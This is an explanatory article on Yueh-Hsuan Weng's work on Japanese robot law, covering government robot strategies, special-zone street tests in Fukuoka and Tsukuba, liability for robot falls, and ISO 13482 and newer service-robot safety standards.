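# Yueh-Hsuan Weng on Japanese robot regulation and robot law

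## What did Japan's government plan for robots, and what did Weng think was missing?

Yueh-Hsuan Weng, a legal scholar who studies how Japan regulates robots that work among people, has argued since 2007 that Japan's government planned early for robots in daily life but gave much less thought to the law they would need. According to Robohub's biography, *Yueh-Hsuan Weng*, he has a master's degree in computer science from National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan and a doctorate in law from Peking University, and he spent time at Waseda University's Humanoid Robotics Institute in Tokyo in 2012 and 2013. He taught at Tohoku University from 2017 and became an associate professor at Kyushu University in December 2023, according to Tohoku's staff profile, *Weng Yueh Hsuan*. He also co-founded ROBOLAW.ASIA, a research initiative on robot law and ethical design, and until March 2026 he chaired a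 working group on human-robot interaction at the standards body of the IEEE, the engineers' association.

Service robots work among people outside the factory, in homes, hospitals, shops and streets. Weng's early papers call them "Next Generation Robots". Japan's interest in them has a lot to do with its aging population. Nearly a third of its citizens are 65 or older, and as the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month* explains, the government has kept immigration tight and looks to robots to fill jobs in health care, elderly assistance and manual work.

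### The plans of 2004 and 2005

In February 2004, the organisers of a robot fair in Fukuoka issued the World Robot Declaration. It describes future robots as partners that live alongside human beings, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. The organisers also called for standards, for public bodies to buy robots early, and for special zones where developers could test them. That spring, a panel under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a vision of Japan in 2025, when people and robots would share homes, streets and workplaces. Weng adopted the ministry's idea and vocabulary, writing of a "human-robot co-existence society".

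METI followed with a Robot Policy Committee in 2005. The committee aimed to create a market for service robots, make them safe, and steer development by mission, so that public money would go to machines for a stated task. The ministry still uses the committee's 2006 definition of a robot as an intelligent machine system that combines sensors, a control system and a drive system.

Safety was on the agenda from the start, and METI had a scale of danger that ranked robots by their degree of contact with people. Contact matters because even a very powerful welding arm can work behind a fence without hurting anyone, while a much weaker machine that lifts patients out of bed has its arms around a frail body every time it works.

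The market forecasts were the part of the plan that went wrong. In the early 2000s, government and industry predicted that Japan's robot market would be worth roughly ¥6 trillion to ¥8 trillion a year in 2025, most of it outside the factory. The nearest official figures come from METI's *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), a briefing for the council that drafted Japan's newest robot strategy. It puts the 2022 world market for service robots, including drones, at ¥2.8 trillion and the Japanese share at 11.7%, or about ¥330 billion. Japanese companies did far better in industrial robots, with 65.9% of a world market of ¥0.8 trillion.

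These numbers don't measure quite what was forecast, because they split worldwide sales by the makers' home country and date from three years before the target. But the gap is too wide for definitions to explain. Worldwide sales of industrial and service robots together came to ¥3.6 trillion, well under the lowest forecast for Japan alone.

### The rules that Weng found missing

When Weng began to write, Japan already had detailed safety rules for robots, but they were written for factories. Its workplace safety regulations required employers to put a fence or enclosure around an industrial robot in operation and to give special training to the workers who program or inspect it. The rules rely on separation, since most accidents can't happen when people are kept away from the moving arm.

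A service robot can't work that way, because contact with people is its job. Weng and the computer scientists Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun made this the starting point of *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009). The factory rules did not carry over, and Japan had no procedure for evaluating the safety of a service robot before it went on sale. (ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, arrived only in 2014.)

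Weng sorts the rules that such robots need by when they apply. Pre-safety regulation applies during design and production, and covers risk assessment, required safety features and tests. Post-safety regulation applies after an accident, and mainly covers who is liable and who insures the loss. Japan already had some post-safety regulation, since its Product Liability Act of 1994 made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including robots. But the Act excuses a manufacturer who can prove that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, and that defence might come up fairly often with autonomous machines.

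Weng uses the term "open-texture risk" for hazards that nobody can list in advance, because an autonomous robot meets unpredictable people in unpredictable places. The term echoes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that legal rules have an "open texture." A ban on vehicles in the park plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's scooter. Hart argued that no drafter can settle every such case beforehand, and the designer of a household robot has much the same problem.

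A robot is carrying a pot of hot soup across a kitchen when a toddler runs in and the grandmother shouts "Drop it!" She means stop. If the robot obeys her literally, it scalds the child, and if it waits for a clearer instruction, it may walk into the child. The engineers could add a rule for soup and toddlers, but it wouldn't cover the next family's dog and wet floor. Industrial robots don't face this problem because factories keep children, pets and bystanders away from them.

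Weng and Sophie Zhao argued in a 2012 chapter, according to the abstract reproduced by Tohoku University, that networked robots could use structured data about their surroundings to run into fewer surprises. But this moves some of the risk into the virtual world. For example, a robot that downloads a map of a kitchen is safer there, but errors in the map or tampering with it become new sources of risk.

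Open-texture risk is a useful idea, but it conflicts with part of what Weng asks for. If nobody can list all the hazards, a certificate issued before sale can only show that a robot handles the ones somebody thought of. This seems to limit what pre-safety rules can do for both me-too and novel products, and it makes liability and insurance more important than a reader of the early Japanese plans would guess.

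### The 2014 council and the 2015 strategy

Ten years after the Fukuoka declaration, the government tried again. In June 2014 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said he wanted to treble Japan's robot market to $22 billion by 2020, and later that year the government set up a Robot Revolution Realization Council to write a five-year plan. Robohub's *Japan's new robotics push* (2014) described deregulation and strategic funding as central to the effort, and relayed an account of a team that had to stop testing a brain-surgery robot because of over-regulation.

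Weng's complaint about existing law goes beyond one surgical robot. He lists ten laws and standards as obstacles to service robots, including the Road Traffic Act and the Radio Act. Legislators wrote such laws for other machines, and different authorities administer them. The police handle road traffic, and the communications ministry handles radio. A company with a walking, wirelessly controlled robot may have to satisfy both authorities, under rules that have no category for such a robot.

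Weng thinks Japan had too little law written for service robots and too much other law that applied to them by accident. He also worries that new robot laws could be too strict. In the research outline on an older staff page, Tohoku University's *WENG Yueh Hsuan*, he warns of a "tendency for over-regulation" when lawmakers face a machine they do not yet understand, and recalls the 19th-century Red Flag Laws, which held back the first steam-powered cars. His advice there is to deregulate first, in special zones.

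The council's work led to the *New Robot Strategy* (Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, 2015), dated 10 February. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Summary of Japan's Robot Strategy* (2015), the goals were for Japan to become the world's hub of robot innovation, to lead the world in using robots in fields including small firms, nursing care and infrastructure, and to lead in robots that work over the internet. A longer summary from the Cabinet Secretariat (2015) calls for a "robot barrier-free society", one that has met the preconditions for people and robots to live and work together every day. This wording is close to Weng's own, and with it the government accepted his general point that society and its systems have to change along with the machines.

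Weng apparently did not go on to write about the 2015 strategy as a subject in its own right. Tohoku University lists 43 papers, 26 books and chapters and 99 talks by him, and none of the titles mentions the strategy, though he may well discuss it in passing. The closest is a talk he gave in Hong Kong and Amsterdam in 2016 on the lessons of Japan's public law and policy for robots. According to its abstract (Weng 2016, in *Regulation of Unknown*), the talk focused mainly on the legal effects of the special zones. His later titles are more about design, privacy and ethics standards.

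METI has since reviewed the strategy in *AIロボティクス検討会 戦略の方向性の骨子* (2025), the outline of a successor. The ministry credits the plans of 2015 and 2019 with closer cooperation between industry, universities and government and with some useful trials, but says robots did not spread as far as it had hoped. One reason it gives is that the plans failed to strengthen system integrators, the firms that fit robots to a customer's site, in the areas that are hardest to automate. The other is that suppliers never created enough demand in one place to keep a production line running. The ministry also says it did not foresee how fast AI would improve.

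In that diagnosis, METI does not blame the slow uptake on law, whether the Road Traffic Act or the lack of a safety procedure. This doesn't refute Weng, who argues that service robots need law to be safe, not that it would increase sales. But it is evidence against using his list of ten obstacles to explain the slow uptake.

### Wright's objection from the care home

The anthropologist James Wright offers another explanation. He did 18 months of fieldwork on Japanese care robots for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), part of it in a nursing home. The home tried out three robots: Hug, a machine for lifting residents; Paro, a robotic seal; and Pepper, a small humanoid that led exercise sessions. Staff gave up on Hug within days because they didn't have time to wheel it from room to room. Pepper needed a care worker beside it to get the residents to join in. One resident grew so attached to Paro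 that she would not eat or go to bed without it.

Wright concludes that robots alone cannot solve Japan's care crisis. In the home he studied, they saved little labour and created new work, because somebody had to move, clean, watch and explain them. He thinks the shortage of carers is a problem of pay, working conditions and how society values the job, and that a policy centred on machines draws attention away from these problems.

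The trial covered only one nursing home and used machines from the late 2010s. Its results are still damaging evidence against the government's promises, because it took place in exactly the kind of institution the 2015 strategy targeted.

Wright's findings only slightly affect Weng's legal argument that if robots work among people, they need safety rules of their own. Wright shows that robots have entered such work more slowly than the planners said, so the need was less urgent than Weng's early papers suggest. He doesn't show that a robot that lifts patients needs no safety evaluation. But his fieldwork does complicate the division into pre-safety and post-safety rules. In the care home he describes, safety depended heavily on the staff who stood next to the robot, and neither design rules nor compensation rules cover staff numbers or training.

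### Japan's strategy in 2025 and 2026

The government has not taken Wright's advice. In August 2025 METI convened ten experts to prepare a new strategy, and by 30 April 2026 it was presenting the result in *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026). The plan aims to make Japan a third power in robotics beside the United States and China, with more than 30% of the world market and sales of ¥20 trillion in 2040. It covers 16 fields, including shipbuilding, police work and nursing care. The government revised the plan within months. *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) counts 18 sectors in the new version and gives its headline goal in the title.

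The plan centres on the multi-purpose robot, which METI defines as an autonomous machine on legs or wheels that can adapt to many tasks and places. Older robots did one job reliably in one setting, so each small market needed its own machine, which few customers could afford. METI expects AI to change that. It cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that the world market for multi-purpose robots will be worth about ¥60 trillion by 2040. The target of ¥20 trillion is roughly a third of that, so it depends on the forecast, and the record of 2004 is a reason for caution.

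Japan also starts behind its competitors. The Cabinet Office (2026) lists nine leading humanoid robots, of which five are American, three Chinese, one Norwegian and none Japanese. METI notes that the American start-up Figure AI raised more than ¥150 billion in September 2025 alone, while Mujin, a Japanese maker of warehouse robots, has raised about ¥60 billion since it was founded. In December 2025, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, METI decided to quadruple its AI spending to $8 billion, with about $2.5 billion for robots, and the government's Moonshot research programme gave priority to general-purpose humanoids. Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040* reports that the cabinet adopted a national AI basic plan the same month.

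The government has moved some way towards Weng's position on safety rules. METI's *Robot Industry*, a list of the ministry's announcements, includes a 2023 international standard for the safe operation of service robots, which Japan proposed. METI goes further in the October 2025 outline, where it says it will consider a certification system with standards for privacy, safety, security and work alongside people, backed by expert testing. The April 2026 summary lists rules, standards and safety certification among the main measures. Ministries must also write and carry out a ten-year roadmap for each field they oversee, which gives those responsible for the separate laws a reason to consult each other.

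Most of this is pre-safety regulation, and much of it is still only planned. The AI Robot Association, an industry and university body founded in December 2024, lists the safety evaluation of AI robots among the topics it will study, about fifteen years after Weng and his co-authors pointed out that Japan had no such procedure for service robots. The 2025 outline covers supply chains, training data, test sites and hackathons, but it contains no post-safety regulation, including any rule on who pays when a multi-purpose robot injures someone.

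## How did Japan open its streets to robots, and what did the Fukuoka tests show?

Weng advised lawmakers to deregulate first in special zones, an approach Japan had already tried. A special zone (*tokku* in Japanese) is an area where the law relaxes a national rule. Since 2003, Japan has used such zones to let developers test robots on public streets. The first was in Fukuoka Prefecture, in the southwest, where engineers from Waseda University tested two walking robots on the pavement.

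### How the Fukuoka zone worked

The zones are based on the Act on Special Zones for Structural Reform, which Japan's parliament passed in 2002. A local government proposes an exception to a national rule. If the ministry in charge of the rule agrees, the local government submits a plan for using the exception. Once the national government approves the plan, the exception applies inside the zone. If it causes no trouble there, the national government can extend it to the whole country.

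Fukuoka Prefecture applied together with its two largest cities, Fukuoka and Kitakyushu, and won approval on 28 November 2003. In their application, *構造改革特別区域計画*, they argued that a laboratory lacks the bumps, steps and passers-by of a real street. They wanted robots tested in shopping streets, city hall plazas, hospitals and shops. They also hoped the results would help the authorities develop safety standards, a registration system and compensation rules for robots.

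The exception was small. The Cabinet Office's *ロボット開発・実証実験特区*, a one-page summary of the zone, describes it as a smoother way to get permission for robot walking tests on public roads. Developers still needed a permit under Article 77 of the Road Traffic Act, which covers unusual uses of a road that seriously affect traffic. The Act gives festivals and film shoots as examples.

The local police chief decides on these permits. According to the National Police Agency's *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験の取扱いについて（道路使用許可関係）* (2026), the chief must grant one if the activity is unlikely to obstruct traffic, if conditions attached to the permit would prevent the obstruction, or if the obstruction is unavoidable for reasons of public interest or social custom. The second ground suits robots because the police can limit the route and hours and require someone to walk alongside.

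In January 2006 the government made the arrangement a nationwide rule, so developers anywhere could apply for such a permit. This ended the legal advantage Fukuoka had held for a little over two years.

### Two walking robots on the pavement

In a 2015 case study, Weng and the Waseda engineers describe what they call the world's first tests of two-legged robots on public roads. The engineers ran the tests at several sites in the zone between 2004 and 2007. One robot, WL-16RII, is a pair of motorised legs that can carry a seated person. The other, WABIAN-2R, is a humanoid about 1.5 metres tall.

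The case study counts 22 road permits. In their application, the prefecture and the cities had forecast about ten tests in the first year and about 250 in ten years, along with 100 companies founded or drawn into robotics, 1,900 jobs and 50 robots in practical use. The permit and test numbers are not directly comparable, because a single permit can cover several tests and, after January 2006, people could get one without the zone. Still, 22 is very few compared with 250. Wakamatsu (2006) reported in the Asahi Shimbun newspaper article *Fukuoka's robot zone breeding ground for innovation* that the prefecture was becoming a hub for the robot industry, though officials were still hoping to create robots that help with nursing or shopping.

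The most useful result came by accident, when WABIAN-2R fell over on paving tiles that sloped by 2 to 5 degrees. Most pedestrians would hardly notice such a slope, but it is a lot for a walking robot. If a robot's centre of mass is 80 centimetres above the ground and the robot stands at right angles to a 5-degree slope, its centre of mass shifts about 7 centimetres to one side, which may be most of the way to the edge of its foot. The fall is a real example of open-texture risk, because the engineers couldn't have listed the slope of every tile in Fukuoka beforehand.

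### Was the fall a defect or a decision?

Weng uses the fall to ask who would be liable if WABIAN-2R had landed on a passer-by. If a product defect caused the fall, the manufacturer would have to pay under the Product Liability Act, but the victim would have to show that the robot lacked the safety such a product should ordinarily have. The victim's claim seems strong, since pavements often slope slightly to drain rain and a robot built for pavements should cope with that.

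But if the robot chose its own steps, the fall might count as a decision, and in that case Weng compares the robot to a pet. Under Article 718 of Japan's Civil Code, an animal's keeper must pay for the harm it does, unless the keeper took reasonable care given the kind of animal. By this analogy, the robot's owner would pay, and the manufacturer might owe nothing. The comparison fits Weng's interest in the "third existence", a possible legal status for robots between living beings and things.

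WABIAN-2R is a weak test of the pet comparison, because losing balance on a tilted tile isn't much of a decision. A better test would be a robot that could take a level path or a sloping one, chose the slope because it was shorter, and fell on somebody. Even then, the victim might not have to choose between the two theories, because the owner could compensate the victim and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer whose software picked the path.

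Weng proposes fitting robots with an event recorder, similar to an aircraft's black box. For a fall like WABIAN-2R's, a useful record would include the forces on the feet, the joint angles and the steps the software commanded in the last few seconds. If the foot sensors detected the slope but the software did not adjust for it, the design is probably at fault. If an operator sent the robot across the tiles against the manual's instructions, the operator is more likely to be at fault. A court would have a record of what happened, but would still have to decide what counts as a defect.

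Japan has since adopted a weaker version of this idea for road tests. Under the National Police Agency's April 2023 permit conditions, anyone whose robot has an accident must stop testing it and any other robot that might have the same fault. They must also keep the operating records and hand them to the authorities if necessary, and they need insurance or some other means of paying damages. These conditions cover only tests under a permit, and the agency's outline doesn't say what the records must contain.

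### What Weng claims for the zones

Weng argues that the zones deregulate in the short term by letting developers run tests that the ordinary rules would block. In the long term, Weng argues, they act as a "shock buffer" between robots and society, so that conflicts with the law and the public come up in a small area first, while they are still easy to fix.

Weng's Chinese-language chapter *The Ideal and the Reality of Human-Robot Co-Existence* (2018) explains the reasoning behind the first claim. Weng sees the Road Traffic Act as the main barrier to robots outdoors, and thinks it unreasonable to make companies develop street robots in closed laboratories. He sees a zone as a compromise between keeping robots indoors and letting them go anywhere.

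Weng compares Japan with Peccioli, a small town in Tuscany where a robot collected household rubbish in a trial in 2010. Italy had no special zone law, so the organisers had to work out an arrangement with the town. Such an arrangement can work for one town, but the next has to start again, whereas Japan's procedure produced a rule the government could extend to everyone.

Weng also warns that governments and companies could misuse the zones. This is a risk because a rule that gets in a developer's way may also protect pedestrians, who have not agreed to take part in a robot test.

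"Deregulation" somewhat overstates what happened in Fukuoka, where the zone made a permit easier to get but didn't change the Road Traffic Act. The fall on the tiles supports the second, more interesting claim, because it raised a liability question long before anyone was selling walking robots to the public.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. Weng's co-authors ran the robot tests that the case study assesses, so they had a stake in the tests looking worthwhile. Some of the data came from undisclosed city documents, which other researchers can't check. The claim that Japan over-regulates robots relies on an industry executive, who has an interest in looser rules. These weaknesses cast little doubt on the fall, which the engineers are unlikely to have invented, but they matter more for the general claim that the zones were worth having.

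### Tsukuba and robots that carry riders

The Fukuoka arrangement did little for machines that people ride. In 2004, riding a Segway, a two-wheeled platform steered by leaning, on a public road led to a fine. The transport ministry's *搭乗型移動支援ロボットの公道走行実証実験特区要望について* (2010) explains that the law treated such a machine as a car or a moped, depending on the power of its motor, so it could not go on the road unless it met the safety standards for that type of vehicle.

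In 2009 the city of Tsukuba, a research centre northeast of Tokyo, asked for a zone where these machines would count as light vehicles, like power-assisted bicycles. It wanted to test them among pedestrians, on pavements already open to bicycles. The police and the transport ministry agreed to allow tests, with safety measures, on certain roads, and the zone was approved in March 2011.

Tsukuba then tried Segways for security patrols, guided tours and commuting. *搭乗型移動支援ロボットの社会実装プロジェクト*, a presentation on the results, reports no accidents or notable near misses, and says that about 75% of the pedestrians surveyed were positive about robots on the pavement. These are the project's own figures, and it used the presentation to ask the government for looser rules. The safety record depended on trained riders who slowed down near pedestrians, so it doesn't show how untrained riders would behave.

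Like Fukuoka's exception, Tsukuba's spread to other places. A government notice, *講ずることとする新たな規制の特例措置の内容の公表*, announced that from about July 2015 companies with an approved business plan could also apply for test permits. They needed the local government's cooperation and had to be able to get the agreement of residents and road users. Today some small vehicles for riders count as pedestrians, according to the transport ministry's *歩行型ロボットの公道実証実験について* (2026), and the safety standards for cars and mopeds no longer apply to them. This is close to Tsukuba's eventual goal of having its machines treated like electric wheelchairs.

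### Delivery robots since April 2023

Wheeled delivery robots no longer need a test permit. An amendment to the Road Traffic Act came into force on 1 April 2023 and created a class called the "remotely operated small vehicle". These robots can be up to 120 centimetres long and 70 wide, and can travel at up to 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. METI's *Automated Delivery Robots to Operate on Public Roads from April 2023* (2023) explains that a company whose robot meets the requirements only has to notify the authorities.

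The notification goes to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. According to the agriculture ministry, transport ministry and National Police Agency's *ロボット農機の公道走行に関する制度の整備状況について* (2025), the company must state where the robot will go, who will supervise it and from where, how big it is and where its emergency stop button is. It must also attach a certificate showing that the robot has passed a safety review by an incorporated association. This is the kind of pre-safety regulation Weng had found missing, but it covers only one narrow class of robot.

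Companies have made use of the new rules. In November 2024, the online retailer Rakuten started a delivery service in Tokyo's Harumi district that covers about 24,000 households. At Panasonic, one remote operator has run ten robots in three regions at once, with AI handling part of the work.

METI already wants bigger and faster robots. In METI's *Future Perspectives on Autonomous Delivery Robots Compiled* (2025), a working group suggests that a medium-sized robot, smaller than a light car, might travel at up to 20 km/h along the left edge of the road. The group proposes three years of intensive tests first. When METI demonstrated two such robots in February 2025, it cautioned that Japan had no clear definition for either kind and that the demonstration did not guarantee they could run on public roads.

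### Walking robots in 2026

The new class has helped legged robots much less. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可の取扱いについて（通達）* (2023) confirms that robots outside the notification scheme still need an Article 77 permit for tests. The Waseda engineers took that route in Fukuoka, but twenty years later it had become harder to use for walking robots.

At a government hearing on 30 April 2026, Yoko Sasaki, a researcher at the national institute AIST, explained what went wrong when her institute invited developers to test robots on the pavements of Odaiba, in Tokyo Bay. Her account is recorded in the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council's *デジタル・ＡＩワーキング・グループ（第９回）議事録* (2026). The developers entered 22 robots, 16 with wheels and six with four legs. The local police station thought an ordinary permit would be enough, but the Tokyo police then asked which class of vehicle a four-legged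 robot belonged to.

Sasaki's team took the question to the regional transport office, which replied that the robot was not a vehicle and asked them to propose a class. They proposed the one for delivery robots because their robot differed only in having legs. The office said it couldn't judge because there was no precedent, and the police then refused the permit because the robot had no class. The wheeled robots later made more than 100 runs in six months. The team could have tested the four-legged robots only by giving them wheels or keeping them apart from pedestrians.

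The police and the transport ministry were more or less waiting for each other. The police wanted to know the vehicle class, but the ministry decides whether a robot is a vehicle by looking at how the police's own law, the Road Traffic Act, treats it. Sasaki pointed out that no rule prohibited the test. This account is better evidence for Weng's complaint about existing law than the executive's word, because it follows one application from office to office. But it is hardly a case of over-regulation, since the robots were held up by the lack of a category.

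The police have reason to be careful. At the same hearing, they described a 2024 test at Chubu airport, near Nagoya, with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. According to its manual, Spot was designed for restricted areas, and its autonomous mode was not designed with nearby people in mind. So the organisers kept it behind cones, or had people walk around it holding a rope. METI's representative also said some four-legged robots are still unsteady and some have trouble with stairs.

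Cones and ropes keep people away from the robots, as a fence does in a factory, so a test behind them can't answer the main question about a pavement robot, which is how it behaves around people. Sasaki said her robots could already walk well enough when nobody was near. She wanted to find out what they do when people come close or cross in front of them.

The hearing also shows a limit of the "shock buffer": a zone can only serve as a buffer for the rest of the country if officials elsewhere remember what happened in it. Waseda's robots had walked on public roads in the 2000s, yet the National Police Agency's briefing listed only two past tests of walking robots, both from 2024. The agency may not have meant the list to be complete, but the transport office in Tokyo apparently knew of no precedent.

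In May 2026 Kitakyushu, which was half of the original zone, again asked for looser rules, proposing that developers be able to test humanoid and animal-shaped robots on public roads without a permit (Kitakyushu City, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *規制改革実施計画（令和８年7月21日閣議決定）概要（主な事項）* (2026) makes a more modest commitment to clarify both the permit criteria and the vehicle-law status of walking robots by the end of 2026.

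The police have said that the criteria for a walking robot similar in size and speed to a delivery robot should not differ much from the existing ones. Izumi Hayashi, a member of the council, worried at the hearing that a rule written only for legs would not cover robots that slither like a snake or combine legs with wheels. She asked the police for criteria that do not depend on how a robot moves.

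## What does ISO 13482 require, and why does Weng want a law behind it?

The police criteria determine where a walking robot may go, but not whether it is safe to stand next to. Manufacturers use product standards for that, and the main one for robots that work among people is ISO 13482. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published the first edition in 2014 as *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*.

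ISO defines a personal care robot as a service robot that contributes directly to people's quality of life, excluding medical uses. The standard focuses on three types. A mobile servant robot travels to do tasks such as handling objects or giving information. A physical assistant robot, such as a wearable suit or a powered walking aid, adds to its user's abilities. A person carrier robot takes people to a destination.

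ISO 13482 does not cover toys, flying and water-borne robots, industrial robots, medical devices, military and police robots, or any robot faster than 20 km/h. Some of these exclusions can depend on how a product is sold, so the same motorised leg brace could be covered when a company sells it to help healthy people climb stairs but excluded when the company sells it as a medical device.

### What the standard says about touching people

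Unlike the factory rules, ISO 13482 allows contact between robots and people. The manufacturer decides which kinds of touch its robot needs and permits them as "allowed contact", but must then show that they create no unacceptable risk.

In 2014 this was hard to show with numbers. ISO warned that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on how hard a robot can hit someone before causing pain or injury. It hoped later editions would have better figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women, who are among the people most likely to meet a care robot.

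To avoid unwanted contact, the standard uses zones around the robot. Suppose a servant robot is rolling down a corridor when a resident steps out of a doorway. The robot's sensors first detect her in the "monitored space". If she enters the "safeguarded space", the robot has to react, for example by slowing down or changing course. If she enters the "protective stop space", it stops. The zones can grow and shrink with the robot's speed, since a faster robot needs more room to brake.

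### Three steps and a walking chair

ISO 13482 relies on ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, for risk assessment. Under ISO 12100, a manufacturer reduces risk in three steps, in a fixed order. It first designs hazards out of the machine, then adds protective measures against those it could not remove, and finally informs users about the remaining risk.

As an illustration, imagine a company that wants to sell a two-legged chair that carries a passenger upstairs, a distant relative of Waseda's WL-16RII.

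Under safe design, the company keeps the seat low, makes the feet wide, limits the speed and closes any gap that could trap a finger. Under protective measures, it adds a seat belt, a balance controller, sensors that keep the chair off steps that are too narrow, and a battery reserve large enough to finish the flight of stairs. In the information for use, it states the maximum passenger weight and warns owners not to use the chair on wet stairs and to keep other people off the staircase while the chair is climbing.

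The passenger weighs 80 kilograms and the chair 60. Halfway up, while one of the chair's feet is in the air, a grandchild calls from below and the passenger twists round to look. If 40 kilograms of upper body move 20 centimetres sideways, the centre of mass of chair and passenger together moves nearly 6 centimetres. On a foot 20 centimetres wide, that is more than half the distance from the middle to the edge. The balance controller can probably cope with that, but perhaps not if the carpet on that step is also loose.

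An emergency stop doesn't help much here, because a two-legged chair that cuts its motors on a staircase falls down the stairs. A wheeled robot that cuts its motors and applies its brakes on a level floor normally ends up in what ISO calls a "safe state", meaning it presents no impending hazard.

So some risk of a fall remains after all three steps. ISO requires the manufacturer to evaluate this residual risk and prove that it is acceptable. There is no general figure for acceptable risk, which depends on the application and intended use. In practice, the manufacturer is the first to judge how much risk its customers should accept.

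### How Weng reads the standard

Weng thinks safe design removes fewer hazards in open environments than in a factory, where a designer who knows exactly where a machine will stand can remove most of them. Safety in open environments therefore depends more on the other two steps, protective measures and user information.

This is right about the chair, whose designers can't choose the staircase. But user information is a poor substitute, because the grandchild has not read the manual, and neither has a pedestrian who meets a robot on the pavement. Design may also deserve more weight in open environments, because a light, slow, padded robot does little harm even in situations that nobody foresaw, whereas a sensor helps only with the things it can detect.

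ISO was aware of the problem that Weng calls open-texture risk. It attached a list of typical hazards to the standard but warned that the list "should not be considered all-inclusive", and it told manufacturers to look for other hazards in each design. Engineers can't foresee every event, but they can plan for general kinds, and manufacturers must consider wrong decisions by the robot, unexpected floor conditions, and people or animals that jump out in front of it.

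Weng also thinks that conformity with the standard may help a manufacturer defend itself against a product liability claim. It probably would, since the company would have a documented risk assessment. But a court could still find a certified robot defective. Conformity with a 2014 standard also wouldn't prove that a defect was undiscoverable, because scientific knowledge may have advanced since then. The risk assessment could even help the victim, if it shows that the company knew about the danger and accepted it.

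Weng finds two gaps in ISO 13482. It has general requirements for stability and motion but none specific to two-legged robots, and it isn't enforceable by itself. A Japanese company can ignore the standard and still sell its robot unless a law, contract or customer requires conformity.

### The certification centre in Tsukuba

Japan opened the Robot Safety Center in 2010, before the standard was finished, as part of a government-funded project to bring service robots to market. It was in Tsukuba, the city that later hosted the Segway trials. The Japan Automobile Research Institute ran it, a sensible choice because car engineers had long experience with crash dummies and durability tests. The centre could check how a robot behaves on slopes, in collisions, under electrical interference and after long wear.

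The Japan Quality Assurance Organization used such tests to certify products. Early certificates went to Cyberdyne's HAL, a wearable suit that supports its user's movements, and to Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed with one half that turns into a wheelchair.

The centre largely resolved Weng's 2009 complaint that Japan had no procedure for evaluating a service robot before sale. It also gave Japan some influence over the standard, because its engineers could bring test results to the international committee. But certification was voluntary, and companies with problems to hide had less reason than others to apply.

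### Newer standards and the gap for legs

Some older descriptions of ISO 13482 call it current and others call it under revision, and both are correct. ISO confirmed the 2014 edition in 2020, which kept it in force, and later marked it for revision. ISO circulated a draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), for a vote that closed in November 2024. It registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a certification company's advertisement for a webinar, refers to the new edition as "EN ISO 13482:2026". This suggests that publication is close or has taken place, but ISO's own listing is better evidence.

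The new edition is broader in most ways. The 2024 draft covers service robots in general, including those in professional use. It adds requirements for cybersecurity, data privacy and robots that ride in lifts. It also goes through the hazards one at a time, and for most of them gives the safe design, the protective measures, the information for use and a way to check the result.

The draft is narrower for robots that carry people. The committee removed the clauses on person carriers, and the draft has no requirements for transporting people or for taking part in road traffic. The standard would therefore no longer cover the imaginary walking chair, at least for the risk that matters most. The draft would classify WABIAN-2R, which fell over on a Fukuoka pavement, as a service robot, but it sets no traffic requirements for robots there.

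Japan's main contribution since 2014 is ISO 31101, a safety management standard for organisations that provide services with robots, such as care homes and shopping centres. ISO issued it in 2023 on Japan's proposal. Operators following the standard have to plan for risks on their own premises and keep reviewing them, which a manufacturer can't do from a distance. The standard partly fills the gap around staffing that James Wright's fieldwork exposed.

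Safety standards for robots that balance have taken longer. According to the ISO project proposal, no ISO safety standard existed or was in preparation for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. The resulting draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was under committee review in June 2026. It covers robots with any number of legs or wheels, but only in industrial environments. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is only a working draft, is meant to collect the rules that industrial and service robots share.

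On 1 September 2026, China.com.cn reported the publication of the first international standard for legged robots, with China leading the work. According to iXBT.com, a Russian technology site, the standard will require proof that robots are effective on stairs, slopes and obstacles. This apparently tests performance, which covers only part of safety, since a robot that climbs stairs well may still be dangerous to people on them.

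China has also written six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. The Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) explains them with help from E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion control part. A humanoid should update its posture data at least 200 times a second, walk stably at 1 metre per second or more on level ground, and successfully grasp a rigid object in at least 90% of attempts. The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second, about half a strolling pace.

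The speed limit is sensible, but it deals with collisions and does little about falls. A 60-kilogram humanoid walking at 0.5 metres per second has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. If it topples and its centre of mass drops 70 centimetres, it releases about 400 joules, more than fifty times as much.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies covered physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or ethics. So Weng's complaint about two-legged robots still largely holds for homes and streets, more than a decade after the first edition of ISO 13482.

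### The Robot Safety Governance Act

Weng's remedy for the second gap is a statute, the Robot Safety Governance Act. He presents it as an extension of existing machine safety regulation that would give robot safety standards legal force. (A companion proposal, the Humanoid Morality Act, deals with proper relations between people and humanlike robots.)

Japan already sets binding technical standards for electrical appliances and requires a safety review for delivery robots. Weng's Act would do something similar for service robots in general.

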